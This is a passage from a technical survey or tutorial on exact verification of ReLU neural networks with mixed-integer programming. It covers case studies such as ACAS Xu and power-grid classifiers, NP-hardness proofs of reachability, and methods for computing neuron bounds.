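Tjeng and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the network is robust and classifies the unperturbed input correctly. If the solver proves robustness for 90 images out of 100, finds counterexamples for 5 and runs out of time on the other 5, the adversarial accuracy is between 90% and 95%.

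### One search over all radii, or many fixed radii

When the radius is a variable, the bounds l and u on each neuron must hold for the largest radius the program allows. For the two-neuron network, inputs from 0 to 1 give bounds of −1 and 1 on both pre-activations. Using the narrower bounds for ε = 0.1 would make the minimum-distortion program infeasible at every distance.

A user can keep the bounds tighter by adding the constraint t ≤ R and computing them only for inputs within radius R. If the program is infeasible, the minimum distortion exceeds R. Running an attack first is a way to choose R that takes little computation, because the distance to any adversarial example it finds is an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

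Wide bounds slow verification. Tjeng and colleagues verified a digit classifier at ε = 0.1, first with bounds computed for each image's own box and then with bounds valid for all possible images. The mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, not counting the 3,593 seconds they spent once on computing the reusable bounds. The search grew from an average of two linear programs per image to 650.

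Repeated queries at fixed radii avoid this problem. A network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller one, so binary search works. Each step tests the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half that contains the answer, and recomputes the bounds for the next box. Narrowing an interval of length 0.3 to less than 0.001 takes nine queries.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five radii around each of five inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly, so it is not a MILP solver. For one input, it found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that none exists at 0.025, so the minimum distortion lies between the two. For another, it proved robustness at all five radii, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01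 to 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A binary search that tests a few large radii can therefore spend most of its time on them.

Binary search is the natural choice when an approximate distance is enough. The single optimisation returns the exact distance if it finishes, but it often does not, even on small networks. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used minimum distortion as one of the benchmarks for a system in which a language model rewrites mixed-integer programs so that they solve faster. The networks in the hard instances had 40 inputs, 160 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. Limited to 600 seconds and one processor thread, a current commercial solver finished 71 of 100 hard instances using the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, and 86 using the best rewritten one.

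### Optimised adversarial digits

Fischetti and Jo built adversarial examples by minimising the l1 distortion needed to make the network output a chosen wrong digit. For a correctly classified digit d, the target was d + 5 modulo 10, so a 6 had to be classified as a 1. To make the mistake convincing, they also required the target's score to be at least 1.2 times every other score.

Such a ratio works only if scores cannot be negative. A target score of −1.1 is lower than a competing score of −1, yet it satisfies the condition because it exceeds 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. Fischetti and Jo avoid this problem because their model applies a ReLU to the output layer too. For an ordinary classifier, a fixed lead such as κ is safer.

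On a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to cause a misclassification. The l1 objective encourages such sparse changes because it weights a unit of change equally at every pixel, so the optimal solution concentrates on the pixels with the most effect. In a second version, Fischetti and Jo limited the change at each pixel i to 0.2 by adding the constraint d_i ≤ 0.2, and the solver then had to alter more pixels. The changes in both versions looked unlike the random-seeming noise that gradient attacks usually produce.

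Fischetti and Jo then timed the version without the 0.2 limit on five networks, all with 93–96% test accuracy, using 100 runs per network on a four-core laptop. Each run was limited to 300 seconds, and runs that reached the limit count as 300 seconds in the averages. The "basic" model used the solver's own bounds, and the "improved" model used bounds computed beforehand, with up to five minutes for each.

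| Neurons in each hidden layer | Basic: solved | Basic: mean time | Improved: solved | Improved: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

The times exclude computing the improved bounds, which is done once for each network. Even so, the largest of these networks has only 70 hidden neurons, and somewhat larger ones took an hour or more. One likely reason is that the pixels could change without limit, so the bounds had to cover every possible image and few neurons would have been stable. The results therefore provide little evidence about how hard it is to verify a small box around one image.

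### Safety properties of an aircraft system

The encoding also allows input regions that do not surround a particular example. Such regions can be used to check networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. The five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

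Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them states that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The input region is

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder from −0.06 to 0.06 radians
- relative heading at least 3.10 radians, so that the aircraft are nearly head-on
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

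A violation is an input in this region for which the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four. This condition adds four linear inequalities, and the property holds if the resulting program is infeasible. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks it applied to.

It is always the negation of the property that goes into the program, and the negation determines how many programs are necessary if the user adds no indicators:

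| Property | Violation to search for | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | That score is above 1,500 | 1 | Proof for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not lowest | It is at or below all four others | 1 | Proof for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" is lowest | Some other score is at or below it | 4 | Proof for the one network tested |
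| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is lowest | One of the other three scores is below both | 3 | Counterexample for the one network tested |

The last counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. A counterexample can also reveal a badly chosen property. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

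These proofs came from Katz and colleagues' own solver, Reluplex, although a MILP solver accepts the same constraints. In a test on eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three within about a second and failed on the other five, while Reluplex answered all eight. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a "very large" constant M for every neuron, so the comparison is better evidence about that choice than about MILP verification in general.

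### Classifying the state of a power grid

Grid operators need to know whether the system would stay within its limits if a line failed. A neural network can classify operating points as safe or unsafe much faster than conventional simulation. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies the margin and minimum-distortion queries to such classifiers. It counts a tie as unsafe, because mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one is the more dangerous error.

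Their minimum-distortion queries map out regions in which the classification provably cannot change. An operator can read these regions directly, for instance as a range of output for each generator within which the network always classifies the grid as safe. They also searched for the maximum wind power that a small test grid could take while the network still classified it as safe. A conventional optimisation gave the correct limit, 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. Their first query for this limit returned 97.4% for one network and 99.12% for another with fewer non-zero weights.

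Most of the error arose because the query left out the limits of one generator that was not among the network's inputs. The solver had set the other generation and the load to zero, which would have forced this generator to absorb more power than it could. Generation must equal load, and this condition is linear, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could add the generator's limits to the program. The answers then fell to 90.3% and 89.0%. On a larger grid, the same constraint moved a guaranteed "unsafe" region from 59.4% of the input range to 65.2%, close to the true value of 66.2%.

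A grid that is safe at one operating point may be unsafe at a nearby one, so a change of classification is not always a mistake. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore computed the true status of every point the solver found and counted only the misclassified ones as adversarial examples. In one case on a third grid, lowering all four inputs by 0.5% of their range caused a network to misclassify a safe state as unsafe. On the small grid, they added 1,152 adversarial examples to the training data and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points with an adversarial example within 10% of the input range fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

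### Which questions have a linear form

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. Tjeng and colleagues state that, in general, the permitted inputs must form a union of polyhedra, and the property must combine linear conditions on the outputs with "and" or "or". The union must be finite because each polyhedron needs its own program or its own indicator variable. For example, one ACAS Xu property excludes intruders straight ahead, so its permitted inputs form two boxes, one for each remaining range of angles.

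Indicators can cover a very large number of pieces. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a digit image by any amount, there are about 80 million ways to choose the pixels, but one indicator β_i per pixel is enough, with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ β_i and at most three indicators equal to 1. Changes of brightness and contrast can also be encoded, because they replace x with αx + γ, which is linear in the unknowns α and γ when the original image x is constant. Blurring with an unknown filter can be encoded for the same reason, and shifting by whole pixels can be encoded because it produces only finitely many images.

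Mixed-integer linear constraints cannot exactly describe an l2 ball or the curve that an image traces as it rotates through a continuous range of angles. The user can enclose such a set in a polyhedron. For example, a box of radius ε encloses the l2 ball of radius ε. A property proved for the larger set also holds for the original set, but a counterexample may lie outside the original set.

An output constraint can require the network to give its chosen class a probability of at least 90%. With two classes, this constraint is linear in the raw scores, because it means the chosen class's score must exceed the other's by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With three or more classes, the constraint contains a sum of exponentials and is no longer linear.

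A property can also compare two inputs. To check that nearby inputs always produce similar outputs, Katz and colleagues encode two copies of the network, limit the distance between their inputs and search for outputs that differ by more than a tolerance. Comparing the copies requires only linear constraints, but the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs can lie anywhere in the input space, so they obtained proofs only for small networks.

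The weights must be constants. If they are variables, as in training, the program multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations from the second layer on, so the equations are no longer linear. Researchers have still trained networks with mixed-integer solvers, but *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) finds the approach promising mainly for small networks and very little data.

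## Why deciding feasibility is NP-hard

No known algorithm quickly decides, for every ReLU network, whether a box of inputs contains an adversarial example, and complexity theory gives strong reason to expect that none exists. The difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the MILP encoding, so it applies to every complete verifier, including Reluplex.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each instance. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" instance has a short certificate, which is extra information that lets an algorithm confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP.

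The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate, but with n variables there are 2^n assignments to search.

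A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for B also gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem proves that problem is NP-hard.

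### The reduction has to start from the hard problem

To prove that verification is NP-hard, we have to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it, for example by turning an arbitrary 3-SAT formula into a network and a property. Encoding a network query as a MILP is a reduction in the other direction, so it shows only that verification is no harder than solving MILPs. Deciding whether a MILP is feasible is NP-complete in general, but some special cases are easy. Linear programs are MILPs with no integer variables, and they can be solved in polynomial time. The MILPs that come from networks have a very regular structure, so without a reduction from a hard problem, we could not rule out that they are another easy case.

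The decision problem in these proofs is reachability. An instance consists of a network with rational weights, linear constraints on its inputs and linear constraints on its outputs. The answer is "yes" if some permitted input produces a permitted output. When the output constraints describe a misclassification, "yes" means that an adversarial example exists and "no" means that the network is robust. In papers where "yes" instead means that the property being verified holds, the problem is called coNP-hard rather than NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for either version would also solve the other.

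### A certificate for an adversarial example

Sälzer and Lange (2021) show in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that reachability is in NP by using the ReLU states as the certificate, with one bit per ReLU. Fixing the states leaves a linear program about as large as the network, which a checker can solve in polynomial time. Any solution gives an input with the required output. Conversely, if such an input exists, the states it produces are a valid certificate.

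For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, the certificate is the activation pattern "both active". The checker looks for x1 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8 with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 and 2·x1 − 1 ≥ 0.5, and finds, for instance, (0.8, 0.5). At ε = 0.2 the network is robust, and a proof of this has to cover all four activation patterns. If every robust network had a short certificate of robustness, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

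The adversarial example seems a more natural certificate, and Katz and colleagues used it in their 2017 proof. But a certificate has to be short, and the real numbers in an input might need a huge number of digits. The 2017 proof didn't limit that number. Sälzer and Lange's argument does, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. So if any adversarial example exists, there is one short enough to serve as a certificate.

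Membership in NP also follows from the MILP encoding, but in general only if the constraints bound every input, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The big-M constants require finite bounds on every pre-activation, which may not exist if an input is unbounded. A perturbation box always bounds every input. The proof that guesses the state of each ReLU doesn't require any bounds.

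### A 3-SAT formula as a network with one hidden layer

To prove NP-hardness, Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs, one hidden layer and one output. Each variable X_i becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network has to check the clauses and reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which correspond to no assignment.

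The hidden layer contains 2n + m ReLUs:

- Each variable has two neurons, max(0, ½ − x_i) and max(0, x_i − ½). Their sum is the distance from x_i to ½, so it is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when x_i is 0 or 1.
- Each clause has one penalty neuron, max(0, 1 − the sum of its literals), where X_i contributes x_i to the sum and "not X_i" contributes 1 − x_i.

The output y is the sum of the first group minus the sum of the penalties, and the query is whether y can equal n/2. The first group adds up to at most n/2 and the penalties are never negative, so y = n/2 requires every input to be 0 or 1 and every penalty to be zero. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the sum of a clause's literals is the number of true literals, so the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Therefore, y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

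Sälzer and Lange illustrate their constructions with a formula of four variables and three clauses. Numbered from 1, it reads

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4).

The corresponding network has 2·4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs and a target output of 2. After simplification, the penalty neurons are

- clause 1: max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
- clause 2: max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − 1)
- clause 3: max(0, x2 − x3 − x4)

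| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Sum of distances from ½ | Penalties for clauses 1, 2, 3 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first input sets only X1 to true, which satisfies all three clauses and reaches the target. The second also sets X3 to true, which makes clause 2 false and lowers the score by one point. The last row shows why the network needs the distance terms. With every input at ½, the literals of any clause add up to 1.5, so no clause incurs a penalty even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

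The translation takes polynomial time, since each hidden neuron has at most three inputs and all weights are 0, 1 or −1. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore give one for 3-SAT, and hence for every problem in NP.

### The same construction as a robustness query

The unit cube is the box of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), so the construction yields an ordinary robustness query. Let y be the score of a competing class, and give the correct class a constant score of n/2 − ½. At the centre of the box y is 0, so the network classifies that point correctly. If the formula is satisfiable, y reaches n/2 at some corner, which exceeds the correct class's score by ½.

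If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause contains three different variables, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. Rounding each coordinate of an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves it by some distance r_i, and the distance terms add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the r_i. Some clause is false at the rounded corner. At the original input, each of its literals has the value r_i for its variable, so the clause's penalty is at least 1 minus those three distances. The sum of all the r_i includes these distances, so the two losses total at least 1. The correct class therefore has a margin of at least ½ everywhere in the box, and neither the tie-breaking rule nor a small numerical tolerance changes the answer.

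These networks also lack the stable neurons and tight LP relaxation that make MILP verification fast. Over the full box, the pre-activations of the distance neurons range from −½ to ½ and those of the penalty neurons from −2 to 1, so every neuron is unstable, and better bounds cannot change that. With l = −½ and u = ½, the triangle relaxation allows the two neurons of a variable to add up to ½ at every x_i, including x_i = ½, where their true sum is 0. At the centre of the box, the relaxation therefore reaches n/2 with no penalties, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

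### The error in the 2017 hardness proof

Katz and colleagues had also reduced 3-SAT to reachability, with small network components for "not", "or" and "and". To keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, they gave each one an extra output,

max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ),

for a small constant τ, and required this output to lie between 0 and τ. They claimed that an x between 0 and 1 passes this test only if it is within τ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that every x in that range passes. With τ = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0.

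The error breaks the reduction. The "or" component computes 1 − max(0, 1 − v1 − v2 − v3), which equals 1 when all three values are ½. Setting every input to ½ therefore meets all the output constraints for any formula, so the answer to the reachability query is always "yes".

Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by replacing the test with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ and requiring this expression to equal 0, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same problem differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still lacks the limit on certificate length. Their theorem was correct despite the flawed proof, so papers that cite it for the hardness of verification need no correction.

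### Ordinary weights and small boxes

Hard instances do not need very particular weights. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability remains NP-hard for eight-layer networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d. It also remains NP-hard if each neuron with a ReLU has only one input, provided that the network may also contain neurons without a ReLU.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the problem remains NP-hard for small boxes. This matters because robustness queries usually concern small boxes, whereas a radius of ½ lets every pixel go from mid-grey to black or white. They start from Positive Cut, an NP-complete problem about a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. It asks whether the graph's nodes can be split into two groups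 so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

The network has one input x_i for each graph node i and outputs the sum, over all edges, of the edge weight times |x_i − x_j|. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, as max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i). If the inputs are 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The harder part of the proof is showing that if no split has a positive total, no input gives a positive output, even when its values are not limited to 0 and 1.

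Suppose a graph has three nodes, with weight 2 between nodes 1 and 2, −1 between nodes 1 and 3, and −3 between nodes 2 and 3. The cut that separates node 1 from the others has weight 2 − 1 = 1, and the network outputs 1 at (1, 0, 0). Because the network has no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the output at (0.001, 0, 0) is 0.001. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can shift the function so that the same holds around any other point. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for one hidden layer and one output on every input region that contains a ball, however small.

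The paper describes the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange's reduction had already settled it for the unit cube. The paper's new result holds regardless of the input region. The argument works because every pre-activation is exactly zero at the centre, so each neuron that depends on the input stays unstable at every radius. The two-neuron network has the same property at its starting input, but a trained network would almost never have it. For a fixed trained network, shrinking the box usually makes verification easier.

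### Few inputs and few layers

All the reductions so far use one input for each variable or node, so they leave open whether networks with few inputs are easier to verify. Such networks are easier in one respect, because a hidden layer of n neurons cuts a d-dimensional input space along n flat boundaries into at most on the order of n^d pieces. With 2 inputs and 100 neurons, there are at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each further hidden layer cuts every existing piece again.

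*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm based on this count. The algorithm lists all the pieces layer by layer and solves a linear program on each piece for every output constraint. With d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, its running time is n^(Ld) times a polynomial. This is polynomial for any fixed d and L, but for a digit image with 784 pixels the exponent is at least 784.

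The same paper shows that the exponent cannot be made much smaller if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Let d be the number of inputs and N the number of bits needed to write down the network. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm decides whether the output is positive for some input in ρ(d)·N^o(d) time, for any function ρ. The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to d, even for networks with a single hidden layer and no biases.

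The proof needs a reduction that encodes a lot of information in a few inputs. The reduction starts from the problem of finding k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another in a graph whose nodes have k colours. The network has only k inputs at first, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node. Each node is assigned a whole number such that all sums of two numbers differ, so the sum of two selected inputs identifies a single possible edge. Three ReLUs form a narrow spike of height 1, and the network has one such spike at each node's number and one at the sum for each edge.

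For example, let the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2 and the blue nodes the numbers 4 and 8, with a single edge between nodes 1 and 8. The input (1, 8) scores one point for each node and one for the edge, because 1 + 8 equals the edge's sum, 9. The input (2, 4) scores only the two points for the nodes. In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required nodes exist and at least 1 lower if they do not. A further step removes the biases but adds one input.

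Reachability is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. In the reduction, the early layers split one large whole number into its digits, each digit names a variable to set to true, and the later layers evaluate the formula. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must also grow at least in proportion to the number of layers.

### Narrow networks with a single input

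The single-input construction still uses wide layers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that reachability is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer. Such networks can compute very complicated functions. One network of this shape, described in the survey by Huchette and colleagues, has an output with 4^L linear pieces after L layers.

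The reduction writes a whole assignment as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers with first digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those with first digit 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network that reads the first digit computes a continuous function, so it needs this gap to change its output from one digit to the other. Binary would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, with no gap.

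The network reads the digits one at a time, making one pass per clause, and records in a second number which clauses have failed. Three neurons per layer would be enough if every input were a valid code, but most real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, and the network has to reject them. It does this by applying a two-neuron-wide block n times, which gives a final output of zero only near the 2^n valid codes. A fourth neuron carries this result through the remaining layers.

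With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the output is a monotone function of the input with few linear pieces. The cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open when the input can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Approximate answers

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an estimate of the minimum adversarial distortion within a factor of, say, two. A small addition to the graph network of Froese, Grillo and Skutella shows why.

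Let the competing class have the score

2·|x1 − x2| − |x1 − x3| − 3·|x2 − x3| + max(0, x1 − 99),

and give the correct class a constant score of 1. The starting input is (0, 0, 0), where the competing class scores 0. The input (1, 0, 0) gives it a score of 1, so the minimum l∞ distortion is at most 1, counting a tie as a failure. Now change the first weight from 2 to 1. No split of the graph has a positive total any more, so the first three terms never add up to more than 0, and the competing class can reach 1 only if x1 is at least 100. The input (100, 100, 100) achieves this, and the minimum distortion is exactly 100.

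The same addition works for any graph. If an algorithm's estimate were always between the true distance and 50 times that distance, it would be at most 50 when a positive split exists and at least 100 when none does, so the algorithm would solve Positive Cut. Replacing 99 with a larger number rules out any larger factor in the same way. Dividing all inputs by 100 and adjusting the weights to match brings both adversarial examples into the range 0 to 1 without changing the ratio.

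Froese and colleagues cite *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng and colleagues, 2018) for the result that verification with a single output is hard to approximate when the number of layers is unlimited. It is also NP-hard to approximate the largest output over a region given by linear constraints within any factor, because any such approximation would show whether the maximum is positive. For their narrow networks, Bournez and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to distinguish a smallest output of 0 from one of at least (1/8 − η)m, where m is the number of clauses and η is any positive constant below 1/8.

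An attack can still give an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and an incomplete verifier can give a lower bound. But unless P = NP, no pair of polynomial-time methods can guarantee that the two bounds are within a fixed ratio of each other on every network.

### What has to be limited for a polynomial-time algorithm

The simplest tractable case of reachability is a network with a fixed number k of ReLUs, and it follows from the proof that reachability is in NP. Solving one linear program for each activation pattern then takes polynomial time, no matter how many inputs or weights the network has. The time is still polynomial if k grows in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size.

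| What is limited | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Total number of ReLUs | Polynomial time |
| Both inputs and layers | Polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with both |
| Layers only, even to one hidden layer with one output | NP-complete |
| Inputs only, even to one | NP-complete |
| One input from 0 to 1, four neurons per layer | NP-complete |
| One input from 0 to 1, two or three neurons per layer | Open |
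| One input from 0 to 1, one neuron per layer | Polynomial time |

Only unstable neurons count towards k, so the difficulty depends on both the network and the box, and network size alone is a poor predictor of it.

### What worst-case hardness implies about trained networks

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network. Practical methods give up either completeness or the guarantee of polynomial time. Replacing the MILP solver with another kind of complete verifier does not restore that guarantee, although it can change which queries are slow.

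NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks, and the proofs use networks whose weights are copied from formulas and graphs, so it does not imply that a typical trained network is hard to verify. It also does not imply that networks of a particular size are hard to verify. The 11-ReLU network above comes from a formula with only 16 assignments, ten of which satisfy it, so trying a few at random would almost certainly find one that does.

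Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the hard instances built from 3-SAT, where the linear relaxation rules out no activation patterns. Tjeng and colleagues verified a digit classifier by solving an average of two linear programs per image, so the relaxation must have ruled out nearly all activation patterns at once.

No theorem guarantees that the problem is easy for trained networks either, and Fischetti and Jo's solver often ran out of time on one with just 70 hidden neurons. The difficulty therefore has to be measured by experiment, and it depends on the training method, the perturbation radius and the solver.

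The worst case matters more if the person who supplies the network does not want anyone to verify it, because whoever chooses the weights can use the reductions to construct a hard instance. For example, they could write the task of factoring a large number as a 3-SAT formula and build the formula into a network with one hidden layer. Proving or refuting robustness would then be as hard as factoring that number. A developer who wants a proof can instead train the network so that few of its neurons are unstable.

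## Computing the bounds that set the big-M constants

The bounds l and u on a neuron's pre-activation determine whether the neuron needs an indicator and, if so, how far the LP relaxation can overestimate its output.

In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, both pre-activations lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and the relaxed maximum of a1 + a2 is 0.6. If the encoding uses bounds of −10 and 10 instead, the upper limit on each activation becomes (z + 10)/2. The sum can then reach x1 + 9.5, so the relaxed maximum rises to 10.2. The encoding is still exact and the true maximum is still 0.4, but the relaxation no longer gives a useful bound on it.

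If the box is instead centered at the input (0.3, 0.5) with ε = 0.05, both pre-activations range from −0.3 to −0.1, so both neurons are inactive and no indicators remain. The margin is 0.5 throughout the box, so no search is needed.

These bounds are easy to find because both neurons are in the first layer. In deeper layers, finding the exact bounds is itself NP-hard, so every method gives up either tightness or speed. To compare the methods, add a second-layer neuron with z3 = a1 + a2 − 0.5, which is active exactly when the competing class wins. Its lower bound can be −0.5 with every method, but the upper bounds differ:

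| Method | Upper bound on z3 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4ε − 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Linear bound propagation, or one LP | 3ε − 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| One MILP | 2ε − 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A negative number proves that the neuron is inactive. At ε = 0.2, only the MILP can do so.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the products and the bias. For the lower bound, it swaps the two input bounds. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. This takes little more computation than running the network.

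Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds in the first hidden layer because the coordinates of the box vary independently, so Tjeng and colleagues use no other method there. In later layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on each other. In the example at ε = 0.2, a1 reaches 0.4 only if x2 = 0.7, and a2 reaches 0.4 only if x2 = 0.3. Interval arithmetic still adds the two maximums, although no single input attains both.

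Such errors compound with depth. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) shows that the width u − l of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights into every neuron add up to 10, the widths can grow tenfold per layer. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that big-M constants from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with depth.

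Interval arithmetic can give tighter bounds if it treats provably active neurons as linear. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute x + 2 and 2 − x. Both are always active and their sum is always 4, but ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5. Treating the neurons as linear lets x cancel, which gives exactly 4. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) use this improved version in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, ordinary interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and the improved version by less than 36.8%. The improved version needs more memory, so they did not use it for their larger networks.

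### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN, introduced in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the LP relaxation, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. An upper bound on a neuron in a deep layer then takes four steps:

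1. Write its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the definitions of the previous layer's pre-activations, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result larger.

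For z3 at ε = 0.2, the two upper lines add up to x1 − 0.1, the same limit as in the LP relaxation, so z3 is at most 0.1. This bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic because x2 cancels in the sum.

The slope of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice affects the resulting bound. Slope 0 for both neurons gives a1 + a2 ≥ 0, while slope 1 gives a1 + a2 ≥ 2·x1 − 1, where the right-hand side can be as low as −0.4. CROWN chooses the lines from each neuron's bounds, and its successor α-CROWN improves the slopes by following gradients. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which runs quickly on a graphics processor.

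### One linear program per bound

The next method finds u by maximising z, and l by minimising it, subject to the relaxed encoding of all earlier layers. *DCEmbed* (2026), a paper on optimising over neural networks, uses this method as a baseline and describes it as handling the hidden layers in order, so that each layer's improved bounds tighten the constraints used for the next.

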